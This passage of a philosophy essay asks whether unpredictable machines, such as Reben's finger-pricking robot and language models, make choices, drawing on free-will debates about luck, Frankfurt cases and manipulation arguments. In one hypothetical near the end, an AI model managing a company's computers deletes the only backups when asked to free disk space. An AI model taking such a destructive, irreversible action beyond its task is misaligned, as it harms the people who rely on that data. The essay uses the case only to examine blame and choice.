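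For Krumm and Müller, the computer's speed, on which both Lloyd and Wolfram concentrate, does not matter. If a correct prediction threatens John's claim to have chosen, it does so whether the computer finishes before breakfast or a week later. They ask whether the computer could have predicted the omelette without containing some counterpart of John's memories of his wife. If it could, John has reason to worry. If every successful simulation must include such a counterpart, then his thoughts also occurred in the computer inside the safe, and it is reasonable to call them the source of the breakfast.

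They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if other programs, no matter how long they run, can typically reproduce its results only by going through copies of its successive states. The formula robot presumably lacks it, because a predictor could multiply large numbers by any of several methods with different intermediate steps. The learned-aim robot is harder to classify. Its makers can guess many of its strikes from where people are looking, without copying its internal workings, but to predict every strike correctly they might have to reproduce nearly all of those workings.

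Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of programs has computational sourcehood, but they have not proved it or managed to state it precisely. Textbook designs for a universal computer, one that can run any program, simulate other programs step by step. But a universal computer could also keep its simulation encrypted, except for the piece it is working on, and then no simple procedure could find the copied states inside it. If the definition allows more powerful procedures, a machine that merely stores its input and counts clock ticks would qualify as simulating every program, because the procedure could do the whole computation itself. Krumm and Müller suggest requiring that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the simulation, but they leave open what "similar" should mean.

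Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that unpredictability is part of being autonomous. Azadi calls a system autonomous if its current inputs do not fully determine its internal states, if some of its actions come from its own internal logic, and if it both senses and affects its surroundings. The central theorem is that, for any such system that can pursue arbitrary goals, no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Azadi reaches the claim about autonomy by linking this theorem to irreducibility.

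Yet Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they become. This does not follow from the theorems. A programmable robot with memory, sensors and motors seems to satisfy all three conditions, and computers are the standard example of machines about which some questions have no general method of solution. Azadi builds the exclusion into a later definition and cites the biologist Johannes Jaeger in support. The distinction between organisms and machines therefore depends on Jaeger's argument, because both are irreducible.

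### Turning the temperature down

In language models, the makers can adjust one source of unpredictability with a single setting. To produce the next word, or piece of a word, the model computes a score for every candidate. The software divides each score by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one candidate at random in those proportions. If only two candidates are in play and their scores differ by s, the higher-scoring one has the probability

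1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose that a model controls the needle and has scored "spare" one point above "prick".

| Temperature | Chance of "spare" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 per cent | 0.84 bits |
| 0.5 | 88 per cent | 0.53 bits |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100 per cent | Almost 0 bits |

The scores are the same in every row because the model does any computing about the visitor, the finger and the needle before the temperature has an effect. An operator who raises the temperature from near zero to 1 makes the robot much harder to predict and starts it pricking about a quarter of its visitors, but the model still evaluates the two options the same way. If this robot makes a choice, it seems more likely to lie in that evaluation than in the random draw.

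Most software makes the draw with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so someone who has the seed, the settings and the model can repeat the result. An ordinary language model is therefore more like the formula robot than the random-source robot. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can differ between runs, because computers may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and a rounding difference can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal scores.

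### Predicting the harm and predicting the occasion

A maker may be able to predict the type of harm a machine will cause but not whether it will cause it on a given occasion. Reben did not know whether the robot's needle would prick a particular finger, but he knew what injury it would cause if it did. He told KPBS that he had designed the robot to hurt people "in the most minimal way possible".

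The same is true of the maker of the random-source robot, who can also predict roughly how much harm there will be. If each of 100 visitors has an independent 30 per cent chance of being pricked, the total will be between about 21 and 39 roughly 95 per cent of the time. The probability that nobody is pricked is less than one in a thousand trillion. The maker therefore has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether each visitor will be pricked, but almost none about whether the robot will injure somebody. This difference matters when courts ask what harm was foreseeable.

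Engineers often need only the broader kind of prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can predict every movement of a self-driving car, but that passengers do not need this if someone can reliably predict whether it will arrive safely.

With a machine that learns, the type of harm may be uncertain as well. The arm described so far can only lower a needle to a fixed depth. If the makers of the learned-aim robot also let the training program adjust the speed and depth of the strike, the robot might come to inflict injuries they never had in mind, because deeper wounds probably produce louder gasps. The makers could still have listed every movement that the motors allow. That list would include both the pinprick and the deep wound, but they could not tell from it which one training would favour. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that the behaviour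 of current AI systems in general is likewise unpredictable to some extent but stays within a space of possibilities that people can state in advance.

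## Why unpredictability alone does not make a choice

Reben assumes, without saying so, that a response is a decision if it varies, nobody picks it and the maker cannot foresee it. By that standard, any of the three imaginary needle robots would decide, as long as its maker knew little enough. The oldest objection comes from the debate over free will, where philosophers have asked whether chance in the brain could make human choices free.

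### Chance is not control

The random-source robot should be the principle's best case, since no amount of knowledge would let anyone predict it. The objection is that chance gives a device no control over what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* calls this the problem of luck, and its version concerns a person who decides to steal. Applied to the robot, it runs roughly as follows:

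1. When the finger arrives, everything about the robot and its surroundings is consistent with a strike and equally consistent with no strike.
2. So nothing about the robot beforehand accounts for its striking instead of holding off.
3. If nothing about the robot accounts for the difference, the difference is a matter of luck and the robot does not control it.
4. Choosing between two outcomes requires control over which one happens.
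5. Therefore the robot does not choose to strike.

Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, makes the same point about a person. Jane is deciding whether to confess a lie. A pulse of current in her brain is about to reach a fork, and she will confess if it goes left and keep silent if it goes right. If nothing determines which way the pulse goes, it is hard to see how its direction could be up to Jane. If she made it go left, its direction would no longer be undetermined.

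In van Inwagen's replay argument, from a 2000 passage reproduced in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines her choice. God returns the universe a thousand times to its state just before she chose, and each time lets it run on. The proportions of truths and lies gradually settle, with Alice having told the truth, say, 493 times and lied 508 times. Anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. The original choice differed in no important way from the replays, so it looks like a matter of chance too.

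Replaying Alice's choice would take a miracle, but something close to a replay happens each time somebody puts a finger in the random-source robot. An atom that has not yet decayed is as likely to decay in the next second as it ever was, so everything that affects whether the robot strikes is nearly the same each time. The strike rate in the gallery's records would settle near 30 per cent, much as the results of a roulette wheel settle near fixed frequencies.

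Laura Ekstrom objected that the argument trades on two meanings of "chance": having a probability below one, and happening without any purpose. An undetermined act might still have a purpose. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, therefore restates the argument without the word. He imagines a machine, the Randomizer, that lights a red or a white lamp at random when someone turns its key. Which lamp lights is up to nobody. Clara is deciding whether to turn the key and so accept a bet, and scientists have secretly put a smaller randomizer in her brain. Half the time it works, scrambling her deliberation and leaving her equally likely to accept or decline. The rest of the time it fails, and her own deliberation happens to leave her equally likely to do either. Shabo challenges anyone who believes in undetermined free choices to say why Clara's decision is up to her when the device fails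 if it isn't when the device works. He grants that she may be acting on her reasons only when it fails, but he doubts that this makes it up to her which reasons she acts on.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Franklin rejects the second premise of the luck argument as it applies to people. He argues that if a thief's desire for money made stealing more likely and helped cause the theft, that desire explains the theft, even though the thief might have acted on a wish to do right instead. This seems at least partly right, but it does not apply to the random-source robot, because the decay rate sets the probability of a strike and nothing in the robot is a reason for or against striking.

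Van Inwagen still believes in free will and calls it a mystery. So a critic of Reben who uses the luck argument to deny choice to robots but not to people has to explain what people have that robots lack. But the case against Reben's principle needs much less than the full luck argument. Even if some undetermined events are choices, being undetermined isn't what makes them choices, because then the red lamp lighting up would be a choice too.

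### When someone reads the code

The luck objection does not touch the formula robot, which involves no chance. A different argument applies to it:

1. The same strike can be unpredictable to one person and predictable to another.
2. Whether the robot chose to strike depends on what went on in and around the robot, and not on what an onlooker knew.
3. Therefore a strike's being unpredictable to someone is not what makes it a choice.

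Suppose the robot's maker has lost its program, so on Monday she cannot predict its strikes. On Tuesday she finds a copy and connects a computer that reads the robot's clock and works out each strike before the arm moves. If her ignorance made the robot a chooser, it stopped choosing on Tuesday, although its workings had not changed.

Reben could instead claim that unpredictability is enough for a choice but not required for one. But two identical robots could strike in the same millisecond when only one of their makers still has the program and can predict what its robot will do. On this view the unpredictable robot chooses, so its twin must choose too, unless machines that are alike inside and out can differ in whether they choose. If both choose, we can't infer from a maker's inability to predict a robot that it differs from a predictable one.

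A defender might instead reject the second premise and say that whether a machine makes a choice depends partly on the observer. Alan Turing held something like this about intelligence. In a 1948 report, which the philosopher Proudfoot discusses, he wrote that one person may consider a thing intelligent while another does not, because the other has found out the rules of its behaviour. Proudfoot argues that Turing thought of free will in the same way. On her reading of his views on intelligence, however, the test is how a machine appears to an average person who may question it about almost anything. One engineer's discovery of the code would not change how the machine appears to that person, and a robot that can only lower a needle would do badly under questioning.

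### Coins, roulette wheels and the digits of pi

Being unpredictable is not enough to make a robot a chooser, because a fair coin is unpredictable too, and it chooses nothing. A coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, which is more than the imaginary needle robots have and at least as much as The First Law has, whatever the odds of a prick.

Adding a sensor and an arm to a coin toss does not make it a choice. An engineer could put a coin-tossing device in the base of a needle robot, so that a finger starts a toss and heads brings the needle down. This robot would be as unpredictable as a two-outcome machine can be. If the engineer then weighted the coin to land heads nine times in ten, the uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, yet nobody would conclude that the robot now did about half as much choosing. Any extra steps in Reben's software would help make the result a choice if they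 compared pricking with sparing, but not if they only hid the result.

When two friends toss a coin to decide who pays the bill, they have chosen to go by the toss, but the coin hasn't chosen either of them. Likewise, the needle robot's engineer chose to leave the outcome to chance.

Randomness can even be a sign that an agent has less control. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) describes a conscientious criminal who knows what is right but cannot always resist doing wrong. His conduct varies randomly between good and evil, and in the paper's model this variation shows that his free will is weak.

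Turing thought about machines much like these robots. In 1950 he described a "digital computer with a random element", whose program might tell it to throw a die and store the number. He said people sometimes credited such a machine with free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". In a radio talk the next year he asked how a machine that imitates a brain could at least appear to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, which would make it like the random-source robot. But he thought even this was unnecessary, because a machine can easily look random to anyone who does not know how it works. In a 1948 report he had already suggested using the digits of pi in place of dice, which would make the machine like the formula robot.

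Turing avoided saying that a machine with a random element has "free will", and Proudfoot thinks the reason is easy to guess. A machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped somewhere else.

He also proposed giving a learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in making its choices. An experimenter could steer the machine by faking the tape at, say, ten places. About one machine in 1,024 would have the same ten digits by luck and develop just as well. The machine reads a digit the same way whether it is random or faked. If Reben had written such a tape for his robot, he would have picked the fingers. With a random tape, he would no longer pick them, but the robot would still have no means of picking them itself.

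### A rule with a random switch

In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018), the computer scientist Eric Sanchis builds free will partly out of randomness. He defines an agent as having free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random. In his example, an agent has to reach a place up to ten kilometres away. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey but dry, and walks if the weather is fine. A switch then either leaves this choice alone or starts a random draw among driving, cycling, walking and staying put. He calls staying put the "empty choice" and says it can work as a veto. He thinks the agent would be like an accounting program if it only followed the rule, and erratic if it only chose at random.

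Suppose the switch starts a draw on one sunny day in ten. The agent then walks on 92.5 per cent of sunny days and drives, cycles or stays put on 2.5 per cent each. Many replays of a sunny morning would produce roughly the same proportions. When the agent drives, nothing about the weather or the errand favours driving, because all its reasons are in the rule and the switch has discarded the rule's result. Sanchis says what sets off the switch could represent an intuition or a change of mood. That might help if the mood were relevant to the errand, but then it would be one more reason for the rule to take into account.

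The definition also depends on what an observer counts as an input. He calls a component unpredictable if the same inputs can produce different outputs at different times, but he allows an ordinary computer program to make the random draw. If an observer counts that program's seed as an input, both of the agent's components are predictable, and the agent has no free will under the definition.

Sanchis accepts that randomness by itself is not free will, so the coin example does not count against his view. But it is unclear what randomness adds to the rule. He criticises an older kind of model, which he traces to William James, where an agent first generates options, some of them perhaps by chance, and then selects one without any randomness. He objects that a chess program would qualify as free under this model. Yet a chess program would also meet his own definition if its programmers made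 it occasionally discard its best move and play a random one. This change would make the program play worse, and it is hard to see how it would make it any freer.

### Torn between two reasons

The philosopher Robert Kane believes that free will needs indeterminism, but in *Free Will* he agrees that an undetermined outcome with a real alternative can still fall short of it. In one of his examples, a man means to press the button for black coffee but presses the one for coffee with cream because of a chance event in his brain. In another, God has fixed everybody's purposes, and chance only makes people bungle them. Kane thinks these people would lack free will because they could do otherwise only by accident. The random-source robot is even further from free will, since it has no purpose for chance to upset.

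Kane thinks chance matters when people are torn between reasons they already have. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She believes she ought to stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. He supposes that two networks in her brain embody these motives, and that each creates noise that hinders the other. It is undetermined which network will reach the threshold for a choice, but either way she will have done something she was trying to do, for a reason she already had.

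He defends this with cases in which chance is no excuse. A husband swings his arm to break a glass tabletop, and chance events in his nerves leave it undetermined whether he will hit it hard enough. If it breaks, chance would be a poor excuse to give his wife. Three assassins with a 50, an 80 and a 100 per cent chance of hitting their target are equally guilty if they all succeed.

These cases show that when someone succeeds at what they were trying to do, it can still be their act even if success depended on chance. They help less with the luck objection, because the husband and the assassins each have only one aim. The businesswoman has two, and if her choice were replayed, she would sometimes go to the alley and sometimes to the meeting, with nothing beforehand to explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that success can make the husband's act free only if his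 effort was already free. Kane therefore needs to explain what makes the businesswoman's two efforts free, and pointing to her earlier choices does not work for the first ones she made as a child. He accepts that such choices are somewhat arbitrary, and compares them to experiments for which a person takes responsibility without conclusive reasons.

To meet Kane's conditions, a machine would need two conflicting aims and reasons for each. It would have to be trying to act on both, and the conflict itself would have to produce genuine indeterminism. The needle robot run by a language model would not qualify, even if radium supplied the randomness, because the model finishes weighing the options before the random draw. Kane insists that there is no point at which the effort stops and chance takes over. He describes indeterminism as "an ingredient in a larger goal-directed" process, so a needle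 robot would need the rest of that process as well.

### Unpredictability without a probability

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability. He agrees that a radioactive atom is not free in any interesting sense, because physicists can state the probability that it will decay. He borrows the term "Knightian" from economics and defines Knightian freedom as unpredictability that nobody can reliably express even as a probability. The weather probably lacks it, since forecasters can give well-calibrated odds of rain.

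The argument from observers largely does not apply to this proposal. Aaronson asks whether any technology allowed by the laws of physics could predict a system without destroying it, not whether a particular person can predict it. Reading the formula robot's program and clock is physically possible, so the robot was never free in his sense, even while its maker had lost the code.

Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of replaying a choice many times: the proportions of outcomes settle somewhere between zero and one, every replay goes the same way, or the proportions never settle. The random-source robot would give the first result and the formula robot the second. Knightian freedom fits best with the third. Proportions that never settled would look less like rolls of a loaded die, but they would not show that the agent controlled the outcomes.

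Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether human brains have this freedom. Chaotic processes might magnify tiny details of the world's initial conditions that nobody could ever learn. He says his picture is false if brains turn out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

The demand rules out ordinary software, because anyone can copy a program and run the copy to see what it will do. Adding radium as a source of randomness would not help, because the odds of its decay are known. The machine would need a physical source whose odds no possible instrument could measure, and that source would have to affect what the machine does.

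Even that would not make the robot a chooser. Aaronson separates the "free" in free will from the "will", the idea that a choice is really one's own, and he thinks science cannot test the latter. He grants that free will is not the same as unpredictability, though he tends to regard Knightian unpredictability as necessary for it. Suppose that animal brains have Knightian freedom, and that an engineer wires the robot's needle to the twitches of a sleeping dog. The robot's strikes might then be unpredictable in Aaronson's strong sense, but neither the robot nor the dog would be choosing whom to prick.

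## Whether a machine can choose what its designer foresaw

Unpredictability is not enough to make a robot's strike a choice, but it might be necessary. Reben distinguishes his robot from a land mine partly because everyone knows what the mine will do when somebody steps on it. But if foresight ruled out choice, testing a machine more thoroughly would make it less able to choose, and a machine that its engineers understood completely could not choose anything.

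### Predictable for a reason

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) offers himself as a counterexample. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else at restaurants. Friends who know this can predict his order, but the order is still up to him. Like the judge who turns down every bribe, he is predictable because he has a reason and acts on it.

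His friends could predict just as well that he would sneeze in a meadow if he had hay fever, but nobody would call the sneeze a choice. They predict the drink from a preference that leads him to order it, and the sneeze from a reflex that his preferences don't affect. The needle robots differ in a similar way. An engineer can predict the learned-aim robot's strikes from where visitors are looking, which is connected with its aim, presumably because people who look away gasp louder. The formula robot's strikes can be predicted from the clock, but the time has no bearing on anything that robot could be said to want.

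Still, List's friends might be wrong one evening, whereas someone who runs an exact copy of a deterministic program on the same input will get the same result. List thinks free will requires real alternatives, as well as goal-directed agency and control over one's acts, so he has to explain how a deterministic program could have had any option except the one it took.

### Open options in a deterministic program

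His explanation starts from the fact that people can describe one system in more or less detail. List (2012) developed this idea for human beings in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. A description of someone as an agent mentions beliefs, desires and surroundings but not particles, so many arrangements of particles fit the same description. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

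Suppose, for example, that the learned-aim robot's software uses no randomness. A full description of the robot's state when a finger arrives includes every pixel of the camera picture. A description of the robot as an agent says that its goal is a loud gasp and that it has detected a visitor who is half turned away. Suppose also that four pictures fit the agent description and differ only in a few pixels.

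| Exact state | The same state described at the agent level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | Aims at a gasp, registers a visitor half turned away | Prick |
| Picture 2 | Aims at a gasp, registers a visitor half turned away | Prick |
| Picture 3 | Aims at a gasp, registers a visitor half turned away | No prick |
| Picture 4 | Aims at a gasp, registers a visitor half turned away | No prick |

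List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. Described in full detail, the robot meets this definition, because the four histories already differ when the finger arrives and each picture leads to one result. At the agent level, it does not. If nothing earlier distinguishes the four histories at that level, they match until the finger arrives, and then two lead to a prick and two do not. List counts an outcome as possible for an agent if it occurs in at least one history with the same agent-level past, so by that rule the robot can either prick this visitor or hold off.

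On an older compatibilist account, someone could have done otherwise if they would have succeeded had they tried. List rejects this account because the condition is too easy to satisfy. A man too obsessed ever to try to resist his obsession would still have succeeded if he had tried. Likewise, any needle robot would have held off if its program had issued that command, even a robot whose program never issues it.

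An obvious objection to List is that the openness in the table is only ignorance. The agent-level description leaves out the pixels, and anyone who knows them knows what the arm will do. If the four pictures are equally likely, knowing only the middle column leaves one bit of uncertainty about the arm, while knowing the first column leaves none. On this view, the robot's open options look much like the unpredictability of the formula robot, which disappeared when its maker found the code.

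List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, replies that it is a mistake to treat only the detailed description as correct. The system is deterministic at one level and indeterministic at the other, so whether it is deterministic depends on which level is meant. For List, the right level is the one that explains the behaviour, regardless of what anybody knows. Economists explain why shoppers respond to prices by assuming that they compare options, and an account of the shoppers' particles would lose that explanation. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (1)*, List considers such levels part of reality, not just ways of describing it, because our explanations cannot do without them. On this view, an engineer who copies the camera picture does not remove any of the robot's options.

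This answers the charge that the options depend on who is looking, but the objection has another version. Suppose the camera took picture 1. The histories in which the arm stays up begin from pictures 3 and 4, so they seem to show what the robot would have done in a slightly different situation, not what it could have done in this one. Gebharter (2019) argues in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent level. Galeazzi and Rendsvig reach a similar conclusion in *On the foundations of the problem of free will*. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles thinks that different senses of "possible" can help the compatibilist, but even he calls List's version questionable. The dispute is about which details to hold fixed when asking what somebody could have done, and it counts in List's favour that explanations of human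 choices never hold the state of the particles fixed.

Such open futures are also very common. "The coin is in the air" fits countless exact states, about half of which lead to heads, and the corroded mine has open futures too. List doesn't have to say that either can choose, because he attributes free will only where treating a system as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than doing without. He denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because a mechanical description explains them equally well, and the formula robot fails for the same reason. So the branching in the table removes an obstacle to saying that a machine chooses, but it gives no positive reason to think so.

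Treating the branching as what makes a choice free raises a further problem. The pixels that separate picture 1 from picture 3 have nothing to do with gasps, so nothing at the agent level explains why the arm came down instead of staying up, which is the luck problem again. If the robot's aim and what it registered did settle what the arm did, all four pictures would lead to the same result and there would be no branch. List's own order at the restaurant seems to have been settled in this way. His model implies that he could not have ordered wine unless some arrangement of his particles that fits his dislike of alcohol leads to his ordering it. He might answer that explaining an order as a choice already presupposes other options on the menu, but that is a different argument from the one about levels.

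### The intervener who never acts

Perhaps choosing does not require an open alternative. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black would rather keep his intentions hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide against it, Black will make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part.

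An engineer could add a guard like Black to the learned-aim robot. The guard monitors the program and forces the needle down whenever the program is not going to prick someone, so every visitor who puts a finger in will be pricked. But when the program brings the needle down itself, the guard does nothing, and the strike is no less the robot's own than it would be without the guard.

Critics, among them Robert Kane and David Widerker, asked how Black can know what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something has already determined it, and whether a determined decision can be free is the point in dispute. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide the other way. The guard in the robot can predict the decision because it can run a copy of a deterministic program. Frankfurt's case therefore cannot prove to a sceptic that determinism leaves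 room for choice. It does support the narrower point that another party's foreknowledge of a choice does not make it any less a choice, as long as the foreknowledge does not influence it.

List still thinks that free choice requires alternatives, but he suggests separating the agent's own state from the state of the surroundings. We can then say that Jones's inability to do otherwise comes from Black, not from anything in Jones. Even philosophers who believe that a designer can take away freedom tend to think that prediction alone does not threaten it. Deery and Nahmias write in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that Alfred Mele and Derk Pereboom both deny that someone who predicts an act in order to ensure it, but never intervenes, threatens free will as a manipulator does.

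### A man made to steal a wallet

Mele's zygote argument is about a designer who does more than predict. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its exact state. She wants a certain theft to happen in thirty years' time. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who commits it, and she puts the atoms together in that way. Deery and Nahmias call the man Manny. At the age of thirty he finds a wallet on an empty street, thinks it over, and keeps the $100 inside. Danny does exactly the same in a deterministic universe, but nobody designed him. Both men can reflect on their desires and respond to reasons, and neither has a compulsion to steal. The argument runs:

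1. Because of the way Diana designed him, Manny does not steal the money freely and is not morally responsible for stealing it.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Manny from Danny.
3. Therefore Danny is not free or responsible either, and free will is incompatible with determinism.

The first premise depends on the reader's sense that Manny is Diana's instrument. Not everyone shares that sense, and Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument. The second premise is plausible because the past and the laws of nature determine both thefts through the same thoughts.

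Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four cases. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate the brain of a man called Plum, and he commits a murder. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously as a child, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no difference between consecutive cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so if Plum is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the fourth.

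One reply is to accept that Manny is free, as John Martin Fischer does in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive a child intending that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. Fischer considers their intention completely irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible. He does think some manipulation removes responsibility. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds Plum responsible in the second case but not in the first, where the scientists intervene directly and Plum does not own the process that produces his decision.

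In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana is not nervous. If she gave the man free will, she ought to worry that he will not use it as she would like, and her confidence suggests to Todd that he cannot do otherwise. But List's friends are not nervous about his order either. Diana picked the reasons she relies on, whereas List's friends only learned what his were. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can accept Todd's point and still hold the man responsible, since Todd is arguing against the view that a determined agent could have done otherwise.

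The other main reply is to find a difference between design and ordinary determinism. Deery and Nahmias proposed one in a 2017 paper, which Tierney and Glick explain and criticise in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*. Deery and Nahmias look for the "causal source" of an act, the factor most robustly connected with it. They test a connection by changing the factor, to see how widely the act varies with it, and by changing the circumstances, to see whether the connection survives. If a police officer had walked down the street, Danny would have left the wallet alone. But Diana wanted the theft and could foresee the officer, so she would have designed Manny to steal anyway. Her decision is therefore more robustly connected with the theft than Manny's own deliberation is, which makes her its source. Danny is the source of his own theft because no one designed him to commit it.

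Tierney and Glick object that the two tests can conflict. When a mafia boss hires an assassin, the assassin ranks higher on the first test, because he chooses the method, day and hour, so the murder varies more closely with his decision. The boss ranks higher on the second, because the strong incentive he gives the assassin connects his decision with the murder across a wider range of circumstances. If the second test counts for more, the boss is the source and the assassin is not responsible, which is hard to believe. If the first counts for more, Diana may not be the source of Manny's theft. Deery and Nahmias allow two people to tie as sources and share responsibility. That seems natural for the boss and the assassin, but it leaves unclear why Manny could not share responsibility for the theft with Diana.

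In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias add that Diana could not exist in a universe with laws like ours, even a deterministic one. They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and should light up a sign at midnight. Just as the first domino topples, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and disables the sign's switch. No information travels faster than light, so nobody standing beside the first domino as it fell could have known about the flare. Likewise, over Manny's thirty years, distant events that Diana could not have known about have plenty of time to reach him.

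That is a serious limit on thirty-year plans, but it matters much less for robots. Engineers can control the program, the lighting and the finger for the second or so that a strike takes, and can be practically certain of the result. If designing an agent to do something takes away its freedom, a tiny chance that a solar flare will interfere surely does not restore it.

Mickelson instead concludes from the zygote story that Manny lacks free will because he did not make himself, not because of deterministic laws. But no human being has made himself from nothing either, so this explanation implies that nobody can have free will. It offers no way to distinguish robots from people.

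### Goals that a robot cannot give up

Robots, unlike people, have designers. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that this would prevent robots from being responsible even if engineers gave them every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. Their argument uses another of Mele's examples, in which Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things, until their dean secretly has brainwashers replace her values with Ann's. The two women would now defend the same values in the same way, but according to Mele only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's values came from manipulation that she did not arrange.

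Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in Beth's position. They accept that robots can learn and surprise their designers, but argue that a robot cannot learn anything without an objective, such as a reward function that scores its results. People give the robot that objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it. The makers of the learned-aim robot, for instance, did not foresee that it would target people who were looking away, but they did set it to seek loud gasps. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up a peace activist who has given up nearly all his old values.

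This probably does not separate robots from people as sharply as Hakli and Mäkelä suggest. Nobody chose their own hunger or fear of pain, and few people can get rid of either. Hakli and Mäkelä agree with Mele that a compelled attitude need not come from an agent, so they cannot simply reply that evolution is not a designer. They say that what matters is the kind of process that determines someone's character, but they still need to explain why engineering a drive is worse than inheriting one. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues against them that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design.

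Their argument bears more on responsibility than on choice. The brainwashed Beth still decides each morning which paper to work on, although the dean has interfered with the values behind her decisions and perhaps with how much credit or blame she deserves for them. List similarly treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* sets a higher standard for free will, requiring the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The paper says current AI systems lack this ability.

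### Intending a harm and predicting it

A designer can intend a harm without predicting it, or the reverse. In the table below, predicting means knowing whether a particular foot, finger or task will lead to harm once it has arrived. The trained model in the table is imaginary. It manages a company's computers, and it deletes the only backups when someone asks it to free some disk space.

| | The designer predicted the harm | The designer did not predict the harm |
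|---|---|---|
| The designer intended the harm | A working land mine; Manny's theft | A prick from Reben's robot |
| The designer did not intend the harm | The trained model, if its developers saw it delete backups in tests and released it anyway | The trained model, if the deletion surprised its developers |

If the developers ran one more test and discovered that their model deletes backups, an unforeseen harm would become a foreseen one without any change in the model. As with the maker who finds her robot's lost program, the discovery cannot affect whether the machine chooses. It does affect what the developers are to blame for, because they now have a chance to prevent the harm.

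Intention makes more of a difference, because designers who intend a harm usually shape the machine to bring it about. A saboteur who wanted the backups deleted would keep retraining the model until it deleted them. Like Diana, the saboteur would have corrected the design if it had led to any other result, and this makes the deletion the saboteur's own act in a way that it is not the careless developers'. But if the careless developers had accidentally produced a model with exactly the same settings, either both models would choose or neither would.

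Deery and Nahmias would probably treat the two models differently and say that the saboteur, not the model, is the source of the first deletion. They do accept, as Tierney and Glick report, that Manny could be responsible for his theft if Diana's decision were not the factor most robustly connected with it, for example if she could not ensure the theft or did not intend it. The case of the mafia boss suggests a simpler view, that the saboteur's intention makes a human responsible for the deletion but does not show that the model has no share in it.

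Reben could not predict what his robot would do, so it belongs in a different column from the mine, but both are in the top row. He intended people to be pricked and built the robot to do it. By Deery and Nahmias's tests, much as on Dretske's account, he is probably the source of the fact that the robot pricks people, and something inside the robot is the source of each particular prick. That does not make the prick the robot's choice, because if a robot tossed a coin to determine whether to prick someone, the same tests would make the coin the source of the prick. When Deery and Nahmias trace an act to Danny, they trace it to the deliberation of someone who can already respond to reasons.

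A harm that nobody intended or predicted is not automatically the machine's own choice either. A boiler that explodes without warning would go in the bottom right of the table beside the surprising model, and nobody thinks the boiler chose to explode. If the model did choose, the difference must be that it had a task and picked out the backups as a way to complete it.

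## Surprise, and why people see intention in machines

A boiler that explodes without warning has not chosen to explode, but Alan Turing thought some surprises from a computer were a reason to credit the machine with originating something. If he was right, Reben's inability to predict his robot might be stronger evidence of choice than the earlier objections allowed. Psychologists have found that people readily see minds in gadgets they cannot predict, which may explain why Reben's claim sounds plausible even if it is false.

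### Lovelace's engine and Turing's pupil

The dispute about whether machines can originate anything began with the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and nobody finished building. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French-language account of the Engine, with long notes of her own. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its purpose was to help them use what they already knew.

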